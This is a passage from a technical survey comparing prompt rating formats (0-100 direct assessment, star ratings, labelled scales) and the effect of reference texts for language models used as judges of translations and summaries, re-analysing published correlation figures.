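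Despite these figures, Kocmi and Federmann present DA as their best prompt. They call it the least constrained of the four because it uses the fewest tokens, and report that "the least constrained template achieves the best performance". But the highest accuracy in their table is 91.2%, which GPT-4 reached using stars with a reference and using quality classes without one. The finding holds for Davinci-003, where DA beat the other three prompts in both modes. They added GPT-4 late in the project, so the finding may describe the earlier results.

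The verbal labels on the star ratings can't fully explain why stars did better, at least when the judge saw a reference. With GPT-4, the SQM prompt, which adds labels to the 0 to 100 scale, got three fewer pairs right than DA with a reference and four more without one. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy without a reference was 84.3% with stars but only 62.0% with the quality classes, which have similar labels, so the form of the answer mattered a great deal for that model.

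### Agreement on single segments

The ranking of the prompts changes when the researchers compare scores segment by segment. These are GPT-4's figures for Kendall's tau-b, with an average over the three language pairs:

| Prompt | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, with reference | 0.357 | 0.358 | 0.382 | 0.366 |
| Stars, with reference | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.382 | 0.353 |
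| SQM, with reference | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.389 |
| Classes, with reference | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.273 | 0.254 |
| DA, no reference | 0.311 | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.374 |
| Stars, no reference | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.359 |
| SQM, no reference | 0.359 | 0.432 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Classes, no reference | 0.304 | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

DA equaled or beat stars in all six comparisons, and its average was about 4% higher in both modes. The contrast was sharper with ChatGPT. With a reference, its star ratings ordered 11 more system pairs correctly than its DA scores did, but DA had higher segment-level agreement in every language pair (0.307 vs. 0.292, 0.328 vs. 0.248 and 0.361 vs. 0.343).

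Averaging partly explains why stars do slightly worse than direct assessment on single segments but not on whole systems. A judge can give a single segment only one of five values, but the average of 2,000 star ratings can take 8,001 values, so the coarse scale hardly matters when comparing whole systems. The small loss on segments is roughly what the theory of coarse scales predicts, although its exact figures are for Pearson's correlation, not Kendall's. The coarse scale doesn't explain why stars do better on whole systems.

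SQM has the highest average in both modes, so GPT-4 may have benefited from a long scale with labels. Davinci-003 did not, since its agreement was lower with SQM than with DA in all three language pairs when it had a reference.

With the reference, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on the ranking of six more system pairs under each of the DA and stars prompts, but its average segment-level agreement was slightly higher without the reference under all four prompts.

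### ChatGPT on five test sets

Because Wang and colleagues labeled only the ends of both scales, their comparison is a cleaner test of the rating format than GEMBA. They used five collections of texts that people had already graded:

- SummEval has news summaries, graded for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency.
- NewsRoom has news summaries by seven systems, graded for coherence, relevance, informativeness and fluency.
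- RealSumm has news summaries by 25 systems, each with one score for how much of a reference summary's content it covers.
- OpenMEVA has short stories, five for each opening, graded for overall quality.
- BAGEL has sentences that describe structured data, graded for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

The table gives sample-level Spearman correlations, averaged over the aspects where there are several. Wang and colleagues report only dataset-level results for BAGEL.

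| Test set | DA, no reference | Stars, no reference | DA, with reference | Stars, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| NewsRoom | 0.504 | 0.460 | 0.439 | 0.443 |
| RealSumm | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| OpenMEVA | 0.507 | 0.472 | 0.411 | 0.478 |

DA does better than stars on all four test sets without a reference, and worse on all four with one. If this pattern were reliable, the better rating format would depend on whether the judge sees a reference, so researchers would have to make the two choices together.

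### How far the pattern holds

The same paper reports enough other figures to check this. The next table subtracts the DA correlation from the star correlation, so a positive number means stars did better. Each cell gives the difference without a reference, then with one. The BAGEL figures average naturalness and quality, the two aspects with results in all four conditions.

| Test set | Sample, Spearman | Sample, Pearson | Dataset, Spearman | Dataset, Pearson |
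|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | −0.008, +0.009 | −0.003, +0.005 | +0.017, +0.007 | +0.021, +0.010 |
| NewsRoom | −0.044, +0.004 | −0.071, −0.027 | −0.028, +0.008 | −0.056, −0.018 |
| RealSumm | −0.028, +0.011 | −0.017, −0.001 | −0.015, −0.052 | −0.014, −0.027 |
| OpenMEVA | −0.035, +0.067 | −0.043, +0.059 | −0.056, −0.017 | −0.055, −0.003 |
| BAGEL | none | none | +0.035, −0.003 | +0.072, +0.008 |

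DA leads fairly consistently without a reference, in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are all dataset-level results on SummEval and BAGEL. Stars lead with a reference in only 10 of 18, which is close to chance. The reversal, with DA ahead without a reference and stars ahead with one, occurs on two of the four test sets under sample-level Pearson. At the dataset level, it occurs on one of five under Spearman and on none under Pearson.

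Ties may partly explain why the stars' lead is mostly at the sample level. OpenMEVA has five stories per opening, so a judge with five possible ratings will sometimes give all five the same number of stars, and that group then drops out of the average. Wang and colleagues don't report how many groups they left out. On OpenMEVA with a reference, stars lead by 0.067 at the sample level but trail by 0.017 at the dataset level, where no group can drop out.

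The averages also hide large differences between aspects. These are the sample-level Spearman correlations behind the SummEval and NewsRoom rows:

| Test set and aspect | DA, no reference | Stars, no reference | DA, with reference | Stars, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 0.451 | 0.470 | 0.420 | 0.474 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.439 | 0.428 | 0.448 | 0.430 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.403 |
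| SummEval, fluency | 0.380 | 0.353 | 0.316 | 0.339 |
| NewsRoom, coherence | 0.469 | 0.428 | 0.431 | 0.423 |
| NewsRoom, relevance | 0.461 | 0.402 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| NewsRoom, informativeness | 0.578 | 0.557 | 0.429 | 0.404 |
| NewsRoom, fluency | 0.507 | 0.451 | 0.459 | 0.503 |

Without a reference, direct assessment (DA) is ahead on seven of the eight rows. With a reference, DA and the star-rating prompt are each ahead on four. Adding the reference moves the lead from DA to the star prompt on only three rows: fluency on both test sets and relevance on NewsRoom. On SummEval, the star prompt's average lead with a reference comes from coherence and fluency, while DA stays ahead on relevance and consistency.

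On SummEval, adding a reference lowered the direct assessment prompt's agreement with human annotators on fluency from 0.380 to 0.316, but the star-rating prompt's only from 0.353 to 0.339. A reference could plausibly hurt fluency judgments, since a well-written example is little help in deciding whether another text is grammatical.

GEMBA's system-level results partly match this reversal. Davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-turbo did better with DA when they had no reference and with stars when they had one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better with stars in both modes, and Davinci-003 did better with DA in both. But adding a reference helped stars more than DA in four of the five models, by 2 to 19 system pairs, and helped both equally in GPT-4. All the sample-level averages in Wang and colleagues' study also show a reference helping stars more, under both Pearson and Spearman, though their dataset-level results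 are split.

The star scale's coarser granularity alone should lower its Pearson correlation by about 6% if the judge uses the full scale. Without a reference, the sample-level star figures are lower than the DA figures by about 1% on SummEval, 8% on OpenMEVA, 9% on RealSumm and 13% on NewsRoom. Granularity could account for most of these gaps, but the NewsRoom gap is about twice the expected size, so something else probably contributed, such as ChatGPT giving most summaries the same one or two ratings.

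### Why a reference can lower agreement

ChatGPT often agreed less with human annotators when it had a reference, which is odd because a reference gives the judge extra information. The largest drop was on NewsRoom informativeness, where agreement fell from 0.578 to 0.429 with the direct assessment prompt and from 0.557 to 0.404 with the star-rating prompt.

One explanation is that a good summary or story can differ greatly from the reference, because an article has many valid summaries and a story opening has many good continuations. *QuestEval* (2021) argues that the range of correct outputs is much larger for summaries than for translations. It also reports results for BERTScore, an automatic grader that measures similarity in meaning, on SummEval, which has 11 references for each article. BERTScore's average correlation with human scores is 0.231 with all 11 references and 0.118 with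 only one. *References Matter* (2025) also reports that automatic graders agree more with human scores on SummEval when they have more references, though not on another test set, GUMSum.

These graders only measure similarity, while ChatGPT also receives the article. But Wang and colleagues' prompt includes only one reference and doesn't explain how to use it. If ChatGPT lowers scores for differences from the reference, it will penalize good texts that take another approach.

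Their results offer a way to test this. ROUGE-1 is a simple grader that counts the words a text shares with the reference, so its correlation with human scores shows roughly how useful similarity to the reference is on each test set. The table compares it with the change in ChatGPT's sample-level Spearman correlation when the researchers added the reference:

| Test set | ROUGE-1's correlation | Change for DA | Change for stars |
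|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMEVA | 0.014 | −0.096 | +0.006 |
| NewsRoom | 0.119 | −0.065 | −0.017 |
| SummEval | 0.192 | −0.023 | −0.006 |
| RealSumm | 0.498 | +0.011 | +0.050 |

For DA, the test sets fall in exactly the order the explanation predicts. The reference lowers agreement more on test sets where similarity to it is a weaker predictor of human scores. The star-rating results follow this pattern only loosely, and four test sets are too few to establish a rule.

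The rating scale might also affect how much damage an unhelpful reference does. Suppose ChatGPT would take eight points off a good story because its plot differs from the reference. The DA score would drop, but a star rating might stay at four. This fits OpenMEVA, where DA lost 0.096 and stars lost nothing. By the same reasoning, DA should gain more than stars when people scored similarity, as on RealSumm. DA did gain more at the dataset level (0.091 versus 0.054), but stars gained more at the sample level (0.050 versus 0.011). The explanation is therefore only partly consistent with the data.

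In GEMBA, including the reference raised system-level accuracy for all five models with the star prompt and for three of them with the DA prompt. Translation leaves less freedom than summarization, and Kocmi and Federmann instruct the judge to score with respect to the reference.

### Human scores built from references

RealSumm's human scores come from the pyramid method, in which annotators break the reference summary into separate facts and count how many of them each machine summary mentions. Suppose the reference summary for the article about Usain Bolt contains four facts: Bolt will run at the World Relays, the event is in the Bahamas, it takes place in May, and Bolt will be on Jamaica's team. A clumsy summary that mentions three of these facts scores 0.75. A well-written one that mentions only two, and uses the remaining space to quote Bolt about his fitness, scores 0.5, even if readers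 would prefer it.

The human scores in RealSumm come from comparing each summary with a reference, so a judge given only the article can't identify which facts count. This makes RealSumm unsuitable for deciding whether references help in general. It also favors simple word matching. ROUGE-1 reaches 0.498 at the sample level, while ChatGPT's best result is 0.195. Wang and colleagues call this a lexical bias in the test set and point out that the annotators of SummEval and NewsRoom graded summaries directly.

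Giving ChatGPT the reference closed only a small part of the gap, perhaps partly because the prompt did not tell it to count facts. ChatGPT may also have been poor at the task itself. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT judged directly whether each fact appears in a RealSumm summary, it was right 64% of the time.

One BAGEL aspect, informativeness, also depends on the reference. It is defined as whether the output contains all the information in the reference, so a judge can't assess it without one. Wang and colleagues therefore report no reference-free results for informativeness, and so give BAGEL averages only for the reference-based prompts. With a reference, the dataset-level Spearman correlation for informativeness is 0.266 for stars and 0.247 for DA.

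BAGEL's other two aspects, naturalness and quality, are by definition independent of the reference, and including it had mixed effects. For naturalness, the reference raised DA from 0.243 to 0.305 but lowered stars from 0.316 to 0.293. For quality, both figures fell, DA from 0.310 to 0.269 and stars from 0.307 to 0.276.

### Limits of the two studies

Wang and colleagues, who subtitled their paper "A Preliminary Study", ran their experiments on the ChatGPT website because OpenAI had not yet released an API. They ran the tests on February 24–27 and March 17–22, 2023, at the default temperature. At that setting, the model can give the same text different scores on different runs, which they say makes the results hard to reproduce. OpenAI could also have changed the model between the two periods. All the texts are in English. The five test sets date from before large language models became common,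 so they provide little evidence of how well a judge separates today's more fluent outputs.

Kocmi and Federmann covered three language pairs, each with plenty of training data, and expect worse results for languages with less.

Neither team tested whether the gap between DA and stars is statistically significant. A paired bootstrap over articles would have been the natural test. In the worked example for 100 articles, the standard error of such a gap was 0.016. Even if averaging over four aspects halved that, DA's lead of 0.008 on SummEval would be only one standard error. The gaps on NewsRoom and OpenMEVA are several times larger and more likely to be real, but the published averages are not enough to confirm that.

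Agreement also depends on which systems are in the test set. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) calculated ChatGPT's agreement with people separately for each summarization system. The correlations for consistency differed by up to 0.5 between systems. An average difference of 0.01 between two prompts could easily change sign on a test set with other systems.

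Other changes to the prompt can matter more than the rating format. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, a differently worded prompt gave ChatGPT an average sample-level Spearman correlation of 0.462 on SummEval, compared with 0.425 for DA and 0.417 for stars in Wang and colleagues' study. The difference between this prompt and DA (0.037) is more than four times the difference between DA and stars (0.008). The wording may not explain all of it, because the two teams may have used different versions or settings of ChatGPT.

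### Later work on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated all four conditions on a newer model. Later studies have varied the scale or the reference, but apparently none has varied both with these two prompts.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a broad study of translation judges, varied the instructions, the worked examples, the model and the number of calls to it. It did not test a star prompt or a plain DA prompt, or compare judging with and without a reference. Its judges mainly list the errors in a translation. The prompt closest to DA is GEMBA-ESA, in which the judge marks errors before giving a score from 0 to 100.

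The study is still relevant because it compares the effect of changing the instructions with the effect of changing the model. It used 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations, and measured how often a judge preferred the same translation as expert linguists. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 63.0% across eight sets of instructions. With the instructions fixed, accuracy across 12 models ranged from 52.7% for Qwen-235B to 74.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts agreed with one another 75.3% of the time. Instructions had a larger effect on finding the errors, where a combined measure of misses and false alarms ranged from 27.0 to 39.3.

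Popov and colleagues conclude that ranking translations depends more on the model than on the structure of the instructions. GEMBA's 2023 figures look similar. With DA and a reference, the accuracy of the five usable models spanned almost nine percentage points. Switching a model from DA to stars changed its accuracy by about 1.5 to 4 points.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, also found that the choice of judge matters. Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, and other models graded the translations with a GEMBA prompt and no reference. In a sample of 3,000 translations, a panel of models identified major errors with the help of a human translation. The 10% of the sample that judges stronger than the translators scored worst contained 81.6% of these errors. Judges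 of the same class as the translators did clearly worse, though their scores were still useful.

Most work that builds on GEMBA has kept the 0 to 100 score and dropped the stars. *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reproduces the reference-free DA prompt as "the GEMBA prompt" and uses it for languages with little training data. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) describes GEMBA as scoring from 0 to 100 and criticizes its weak results on single segments. *Remedy-R* (2025) uses the DA prompt and two versions that mark errors as its GEMBA baselines. *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?* (2024) tests eight prompt templates on eight language pairs, but it aims to predict human DA scores.

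Prompts called GEMBA-DA no longer always use the original wording. The version in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes four ranges of the scale in words, from "major meaning errors" at 0–30 to "near-perfect" at 80–100, which makes it closer to the SQM prompt. It also supplies a reference, which it calls "one acceptable translation", and, unlike the 2023 prompts, tells the judge not to penalize equally valid alternatives.

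## Tests of many scales against existing human scores

SummEval and similar test sets already have human scores, so a researcher can try any number of judge scales without hiring more annotators. The judge grades the same texts on each scale, and the researcher compares how well each set of grades correlates with the human scores, which stay on their original scale. The annotators' errors affect every scale about equally. If those errors lower each Pearson correlation by a fifth, two scales that would have reached 0.50 and 0.45 reach 0.40 and 0.36, and their order doesn't change.

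The design can rank scales for one judge on one task, but it can't show what happens when people use the new scale too, as they did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Suppose the annotators gave two summaries four points out of five each, and a judge gives them 85 and 80. On a 0 to 100 scale the annotators might also have scored the first summary higher, but because their existing scores are tied, the judge gets no credit for doing so.

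### Longer scales

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 grade SummEval's summaries in five formats. In three, it gave a whole number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. In the fourth, it gave a rating from 1 to 5 and could add "weak" or "strong", and the researchers then subtracted a third of a point for "weak" or added a third for "strong". In the fifth, it gave scores in thirds directly, such as 3.33 or 3.67. The researchers call the shortest scale "1-5 star", but they say they requested an integer, so it differs from a star prompt.

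They took one answer per summary at temperature zero, then repeated each format with the average of ten answers at temperature 1.0. The table shows Kendall correlations with the human scores:

| Format | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average | Average, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, "weak" or "strong" | 0.361 | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
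| 1 to 5 in thirds | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.380 | 0.395 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.463 | 0.423 | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single answers, the five-point scale came last, and its correlation with human scores was 21% lower than the ten-point scale's. Having fewer points should by itself lower the correlation by about 6% if the judge uses all five, though that figure is for Pearson's correlation. The drop may have been larger because GPT-4 gave most summaries the same one or two ratings. The treatment of ties could also matter. It differs between versions of Kendall's correlation, and the paper's description of its measure doesn't name the version.

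The 1 to 100 scale is finer than the 1 to 10 scale, so coarseness can't explain why it did worse. It was slightly better on coherence but much worse on relevance (0.339 against 0.462) and fluency. GPT-4's tendency to give round numbers near the top of the range may be partly responsible, but that should have hurt the results on coherence too. Stureborg and colleagues say it is unclear why the aspects differ.

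Averaging ten answers narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats from 0.089 to 0.024 and moved the five-point scale from last place to first. Averages can fall between the points of a short scale, which gives it much of the granularity it otherwise lacks.

The higher temperature used for the averaged answers also affects their results. In a separate test, the researchers averaged ten answers from GPT-3.5-turbo at every temperature, and agreement fell steadily as the temperature rose when the model scored without reasoning first. Averaging may therefore help more than the table suggests, and the higher temperature alone could account for the ten-point scale's drop from 0.428 to 0.389. Comparing one answer with the average of ten at the same temperature would separate the two effects.

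The researchers recommended the ten-point scale and used it in a prompt for a second test set, RoSE, whose annotators had counted how many facts from a reference summary each machine summary contained. The prompt did significantly better than G-Eval, an earlier judging method, on news and on chat dialogues. But it also differed from G-Eval in its instructions, its temperature and its use of a single answer, so the result is weak evidence about the scale. All the judges were OpenAI models, and the GPT-4 version in the table dates from June 2023.

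### Accept or reject, five points and 0 to 100

A longer scale also did well in a test on newer models. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose training data for other models. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had already scored answers by several models, and had three judges grade every answer in five formats. Every agreement figure in the study, including Somers' D, therefore measures how closely a judge follows GPT-4 rather than human annotators.

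Three of the formats grade one answer at a time. The judge replies "ACCEPT" or "REJECT", gives a rating from 1 to 5, or gives a score from 0 to 100. Somers' D has the same formula as the WMT 2014 version of Kendall's correlation. It leaves out the pairs that GPT-4 tied, and the judge's other ties pull the result toward zero. The researchers calculate it among the answers to each prompt and then average:

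| Judge | Format | Somers' D | Tau-a | Tau-b | Prompts with a tie for first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Accept or reject | 0.261 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 78% |
| | 1 to 5 | 0.406 | 0.344 | 0.527 | 60% |
| | 0 to 100 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.515 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Accept or reject | 0.247 | 0.210 | 0.517 | 77% |
| | 1 to 5 | 0.398 | 0.337 | 0.533 | 64% |
| | 0 to 100 | 0.472 | 0.398 | 0.502 | 40% |
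| Nemotron-30B | Accept or reject | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.462 | 78% |
| | 1 to 5 | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 66% |
| | 0 to 100 | 0.355 | 0.297 | 0.401 | 47% |

By Somers' D and tau-a, the 0 to 100 scale is best for all three judges, followed by the five-point scale and then accept-or-reject. The 0 to 100 scale did best even though its prompt describes only the ends, while the five-point prompt describes every rating in words, from "very poor" to "excellent".

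Accept-or-reject has the highest tau-b for two of the judges. Gondara and colleagues explain that tau-b's denominator shrinks when a judge gives many ties. They argue that this makes tau-b a poor measure for choosing data, because someone who needs the best answer has to break a tie for first place at random.

DeepSeek's average tau-b is 2.5 times its average tau-a, probably in part because some prompts are dropped from the tau-b average. Most prompts have four answers. When the judge accepts or rejects all four, tau-a is zero but tau-b is undefined. The other prompts can't produce so large a gap. If the judge accepts one answer and rejects three, and GPT-4 ties none of them, tau-b is about 1.4 times tau-a, and an even split gives a smaller ratio. Leaving the undefined prompts out of the tau-b average would explain the rest of the gap.

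GPT-4's scores also favor a fine scale because they contain few ties. The ratio of tau-a to Somers' D implies that GPT-4 tied roughly 15% of the pairs, while the experts who graded WMT's English-to-German translations in 2022 tied 53%. A judge that separates almost every pair gains more when the fixed scores also have few ties. The 0-to-100 scale's lead might shrink or disappear against human scores with many ties.

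In the other two formats, the judge compares answers to the same prompt. The anchored format compares each answer with one fixed answer, and the tournament compares every pair. Neither worked as well as 0 to 100 scoring. Somers' D for DeepSeek was 0.369 in the anchored format and 0.364 in the tournament, and for Nemotron it was only 0.098 and 0.036. Much of the problem came from the order of the answers. Nemotron strongly favored whichever answer came first, and it called a tie only 42% of the time when comparing an answer with itself. The researchers didn't balance the order in either format, so the results may understate how well comparison works.

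Better agreement with GPT-4 did not lead to detectably better training data. The researchers used DeepSeek's scores to select answers and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection. Four other models judged the results. Training on selected answers often beat training on random ones, but no format beat another according to more than one judge. The test could reliably detect only differences of about three to five percentage points or more in win rate, so smaller benefits may exist.

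### Seven points and 0 to 100

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tests twelve prompt designs against existing human scores. People had rated 501 short sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, with ten or fifteen raters per sentence. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the same sentences. The twelve designs combined four rating scales with three levels of detail in the prompt, from a single instruction to a long guide with examples.

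They converted every score to the 1 to 7 range and measured how far it was from the average human rating. Unlike a correlation, this error increases if a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. Bias is the difference between a judge's average score and the human average, and the table gives its size without the sign. All figures are in points on the 1 to 7 scale:

| Judge's scale | Sentiment, error | Toxicity, error | Sentiment, bias | Toxicity, bias |
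|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The finer scales have smaller errors on both tasks, but rounding can account for most of the gap. The average of ten or fifteen human ratings usually falls between whole numbers, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't match it. Suppose a judge's errors on the 0 to 100 scale follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.33. Their standard deviation is then $0.33/0.798 = 0.414$. Rounding to the nearest whole point adds a variance of $1/12$, which raises the average error to

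$$0.798\sqrt{0.414^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.40$$

The observed figure is 0.41. For toxicity, the same calculation predicts 0.59, close to the observed 0.61. The models may therefore have judged the sentences about equally well on both scales and lost precision only when they gave their answers. Such small rounding hardly affects a correlation, since seven well-used categories preserve about 97% of it.

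Sentiment and toxicity are also easier to grade than summaries. Agreement with the human ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.96 for sentiment and between 0.91 and 0.94 for toxicity, depending on the prompt, so a better scale could improve it only slightly.

### The same number of steps with different labels

On toxicity, the −3 to 3 scale did much worse than the 1 to 7 scale, although both have seven steps. The researchers suggest that the models treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. A harmless sentence should get −3, but a model may give it 0, which is equivalent to 4 out of 7. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and the two scales did about equally well on it. Longer prompts, which explain the points on the scale, reduced the problem with toxicity.

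Stureborg and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between two formats that, by their count, each have 13 possible scores. One format uses the words "weak" and "strong", and the other uses decimals in steps of a third of a point. GPT-4's average correlation with human scores was 0.369 for the words and 0.413 for the decimals. The difference of 0.044 is about half the gap between their best and worst scales.

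Fujinuma's shifted five-point scales test the effect of the numbers more directly, because the prompts differ only in the lowest and highest numbers. The table shows Spearman correlations with SummEval's human coherence scores and 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap:

| Model | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 ± 0.019 | 0.468 ± 0.026 | 0.313 ± 0.056 | 0.336 ± 0.036 |
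| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 ± 0.028 | 0.370 ± 0.042 | 0.355 ± 0.036 | 0.349 ± 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 ± 0.036 | 0.309 ± 0.042 | 0.257 ± 0.025 | 0.426 ± 0.030 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the interval for the correlation is 0.442 to 0.494 on the 1 to 5 scale and 0.257 to 0.369 on the 2 to 6 scale, so chance in the choice of summaries is unlikely to explain the drop. The correlation falls by a third, several times the loss expected from reducing a fine scale to five well-used points, even though both scales here have five points.

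No range was best for every model, or even for every aspect with the same model. Qwen2.5-14B did worse on the two higher ranges for all three aspects, and its correlation for consistency fell from 0.417 on the 1–5 range to 0.176 on the 2–6 range. Qwen2.5-7B's correlation for relevance rose with each upward shift, from 0.296 on the 0–4 range to 0.441 on the 3–7 range.

The models seem to favor particular digits. On the 2 to 6 scale, Qwen2.5-7B often answered 2, the lowest rating, while Llama 3.1 8B usually answered 4. On the 0 to 4 scale, Qwen2.5-7B's most likely answer was again 2, although human annotators most often chose the equivalent of 3. If a model favors a digit regardless of the scale, shifting the scale changes what that digit means and therefore how well the model's scores match the human ones.

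Fujinuma reduced the effect with contrastive decoding, a method that uses a small model from the same family to cancel a shared preference. For each possible next token, the researcher calculates

$$\log p_{\text{large}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

where $p$ is the probability each model gives that token and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the small model counts. A digit that both models favor loses some of its advantage. With a 3B model as the helper, Qwen2.5-14B's coherence correlation on 2 to 6 rose from 0.313 to 0.426, and its average over the four ranges rose from 0.392 to 0.438. With a 3B helper, Llama 3.1 8B barely changed on average. The method needs the models' token probabilities, and Fujinuma tuned it separately for each range on a tenth of the articles.

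The shift made little difference on BigGen-Bench, a test set of answers to many kinds of instruction. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation stayed between 0.489 and 0.517 across the four ranges, and Llama 3.1 8B's between 0.336 and 0.361, each with an interval of about ±0.03. The large drops on summaries may therefore depend on the task or on the rest of the prompt. Fujinuma tested no model larger than 14B, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models have the same weakness.

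### Words or numbers

*PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested ten ways of asking for the score, more than any other study here. It combined these with 24 wordings of the task and three overall structures, for a total of 720 prompts. In one structure, the model is asked for the score alone. In another, it is told to reason step by step first, and in the last, it is also told to describe its emotions. The judges were seven open models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, and none was given a reference text.

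Eight of the formats use numbers:

- 0 or 1
- −1, 0 or 1
- 0 to 5
- −5 to 5
- 0 to 100
- −100 to 100
- 0.0 to 1.0
- −1.0 to 1.0

The other two use words. The model chooses "bad", "neutral" or "good" in one, and "catastrophic", "indifferent" or "marvelous" in the other. The researchers then convert its choice to 1, 3 or 5. One numeric prompt appears to have a mistake, because it offers a range from −5 to 5 but says that 0 means "very bad", which leaves the negative numbers without a meaning.

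In the first phase, every model ran all 720 prompts on 500 English-to-German translations, 500 Chinese-to-English translations and 320 summaries from SummEval. Leiter and Eger then examined the top 2% of prompts for each task. Word labels appeared in 90% of these prompts for Llama 3 70B, about 80% for Tower and Mixtral, and 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2 (Orca).

Two of the ten formats use words, so they would fill about a fifth of the top places if format made no difference. Orca's 8% suggests that numbers work better for it. Leiter and Eger say the same of Platypus2-70B, the strongest judge, but word formats filled 22% of its top places, about what chance would produce. Its best prompt for each of the three first-phase tasks did use numbers, from −100 to 100.

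The formats closest to the DA and star prompts, 0 to 100 and 0 to 5, rarely did best. Of the 21 best prompts, one for each combination of model and task, eleven used words, one used 0 to 100, and none used 0 to 5. But each was the best of 720 prompts on only a few hundred texts, so luck partly determined which format came first.

The correlation measure may also have favored word labels. Leiter and Eger cite the paper that introduced tau-b for their main correlation, and tau-b can come out too high for a judge that gives many ties, as one choosing among three labels does. That could raise the share of word labels overall, but it doesn't readily explain why models differ so much. The researchers also couldn't extract a score in 12.7% of first-phase cases, and they filled each gap with the prompt's average.

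### Testing whether a format keeps its rank

The best format for one prompt may not be the best for another, so Leiter and Eger also tested whether the ranking of formats stays similar when a plain prompt is replaced by one that asks for reasoning. They ranked the ten formats by the median correlation each achieved with the plain prompts, did the same for the reasoning prompts, and calculated Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

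The correlation for this switch was 0.65, which means that about 37 of the 45 pairs among the ten formats kept their order. The ranking of the 24 task wordings changed more. Researchers who find a good format with a plain prompt can therefore expect it to do fairly well with reasoning, but they should test the task wording again.

Leiter and Eger chose the median because it gave the most stable rankings of the six summaries they compared, which included the mean and the maximum. The median shows how a format does with a typical prompt, so the single best prompt may use a different format from the one with the best median. A format that ranks consistently across prompt structures may also not suit another model, since formats that work well with Llama 3 70B tend to work poorly with Orca.

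The same method can test whether the ranking of the models depends on the format. Replacing a 0-to-100 scale with a scale from −100 to 100 left the models in much the same order. Replacing the three labels "bad", "neutral" and "good" with "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous" changed the order a great deal. A benchmark that ranks judges with one set of labels may therefore partly measure how well each model responds to those words.

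In the second phase, Leiter and Eger tested nine of the best prompts on new and larger data sets. None of the nine asked for a score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 5, so this phase adds almost nothing about direct assessment or star-rating prompts.

### Changing the scale or changing the judge

Three of the studies report enough figures to compare the effect of changing the scale with the effect of changing the judge model. In the first three rows of the table, the middle column gives the gap between scales for the same model, and the last column gives the gap between the best and worst models on the same scale. The remaining rows give the average change when only the scale or only the model varies. The toxicity rows leave out the −3 to 3 scale.

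| Test | Effect of the scale | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary coherence, four five-point ranges, Spearman | 0.125 to 0.169 | 0.090 to 0.207 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, 1 to 5 against 0 to 100, Somers' D | 0.051 to 0.089 | 0.117 to 0.140 |
| The same, without Nemotron | 0.051 to 0.074 | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Sentiment, bias in points | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sentiment, error in points | 0.07 | 0.05 |
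| Toxicity, bias in points | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity, error in points | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Whether the choice of model or the format affects agreement more depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek and Qwen agree with GPT-4 almost equally well, so between those two the format accounts for nearly all the variation in Somers' D. Nemotron is a weaker judge, and replacing it improves agreement more than changing the scale from five points to 0–100.

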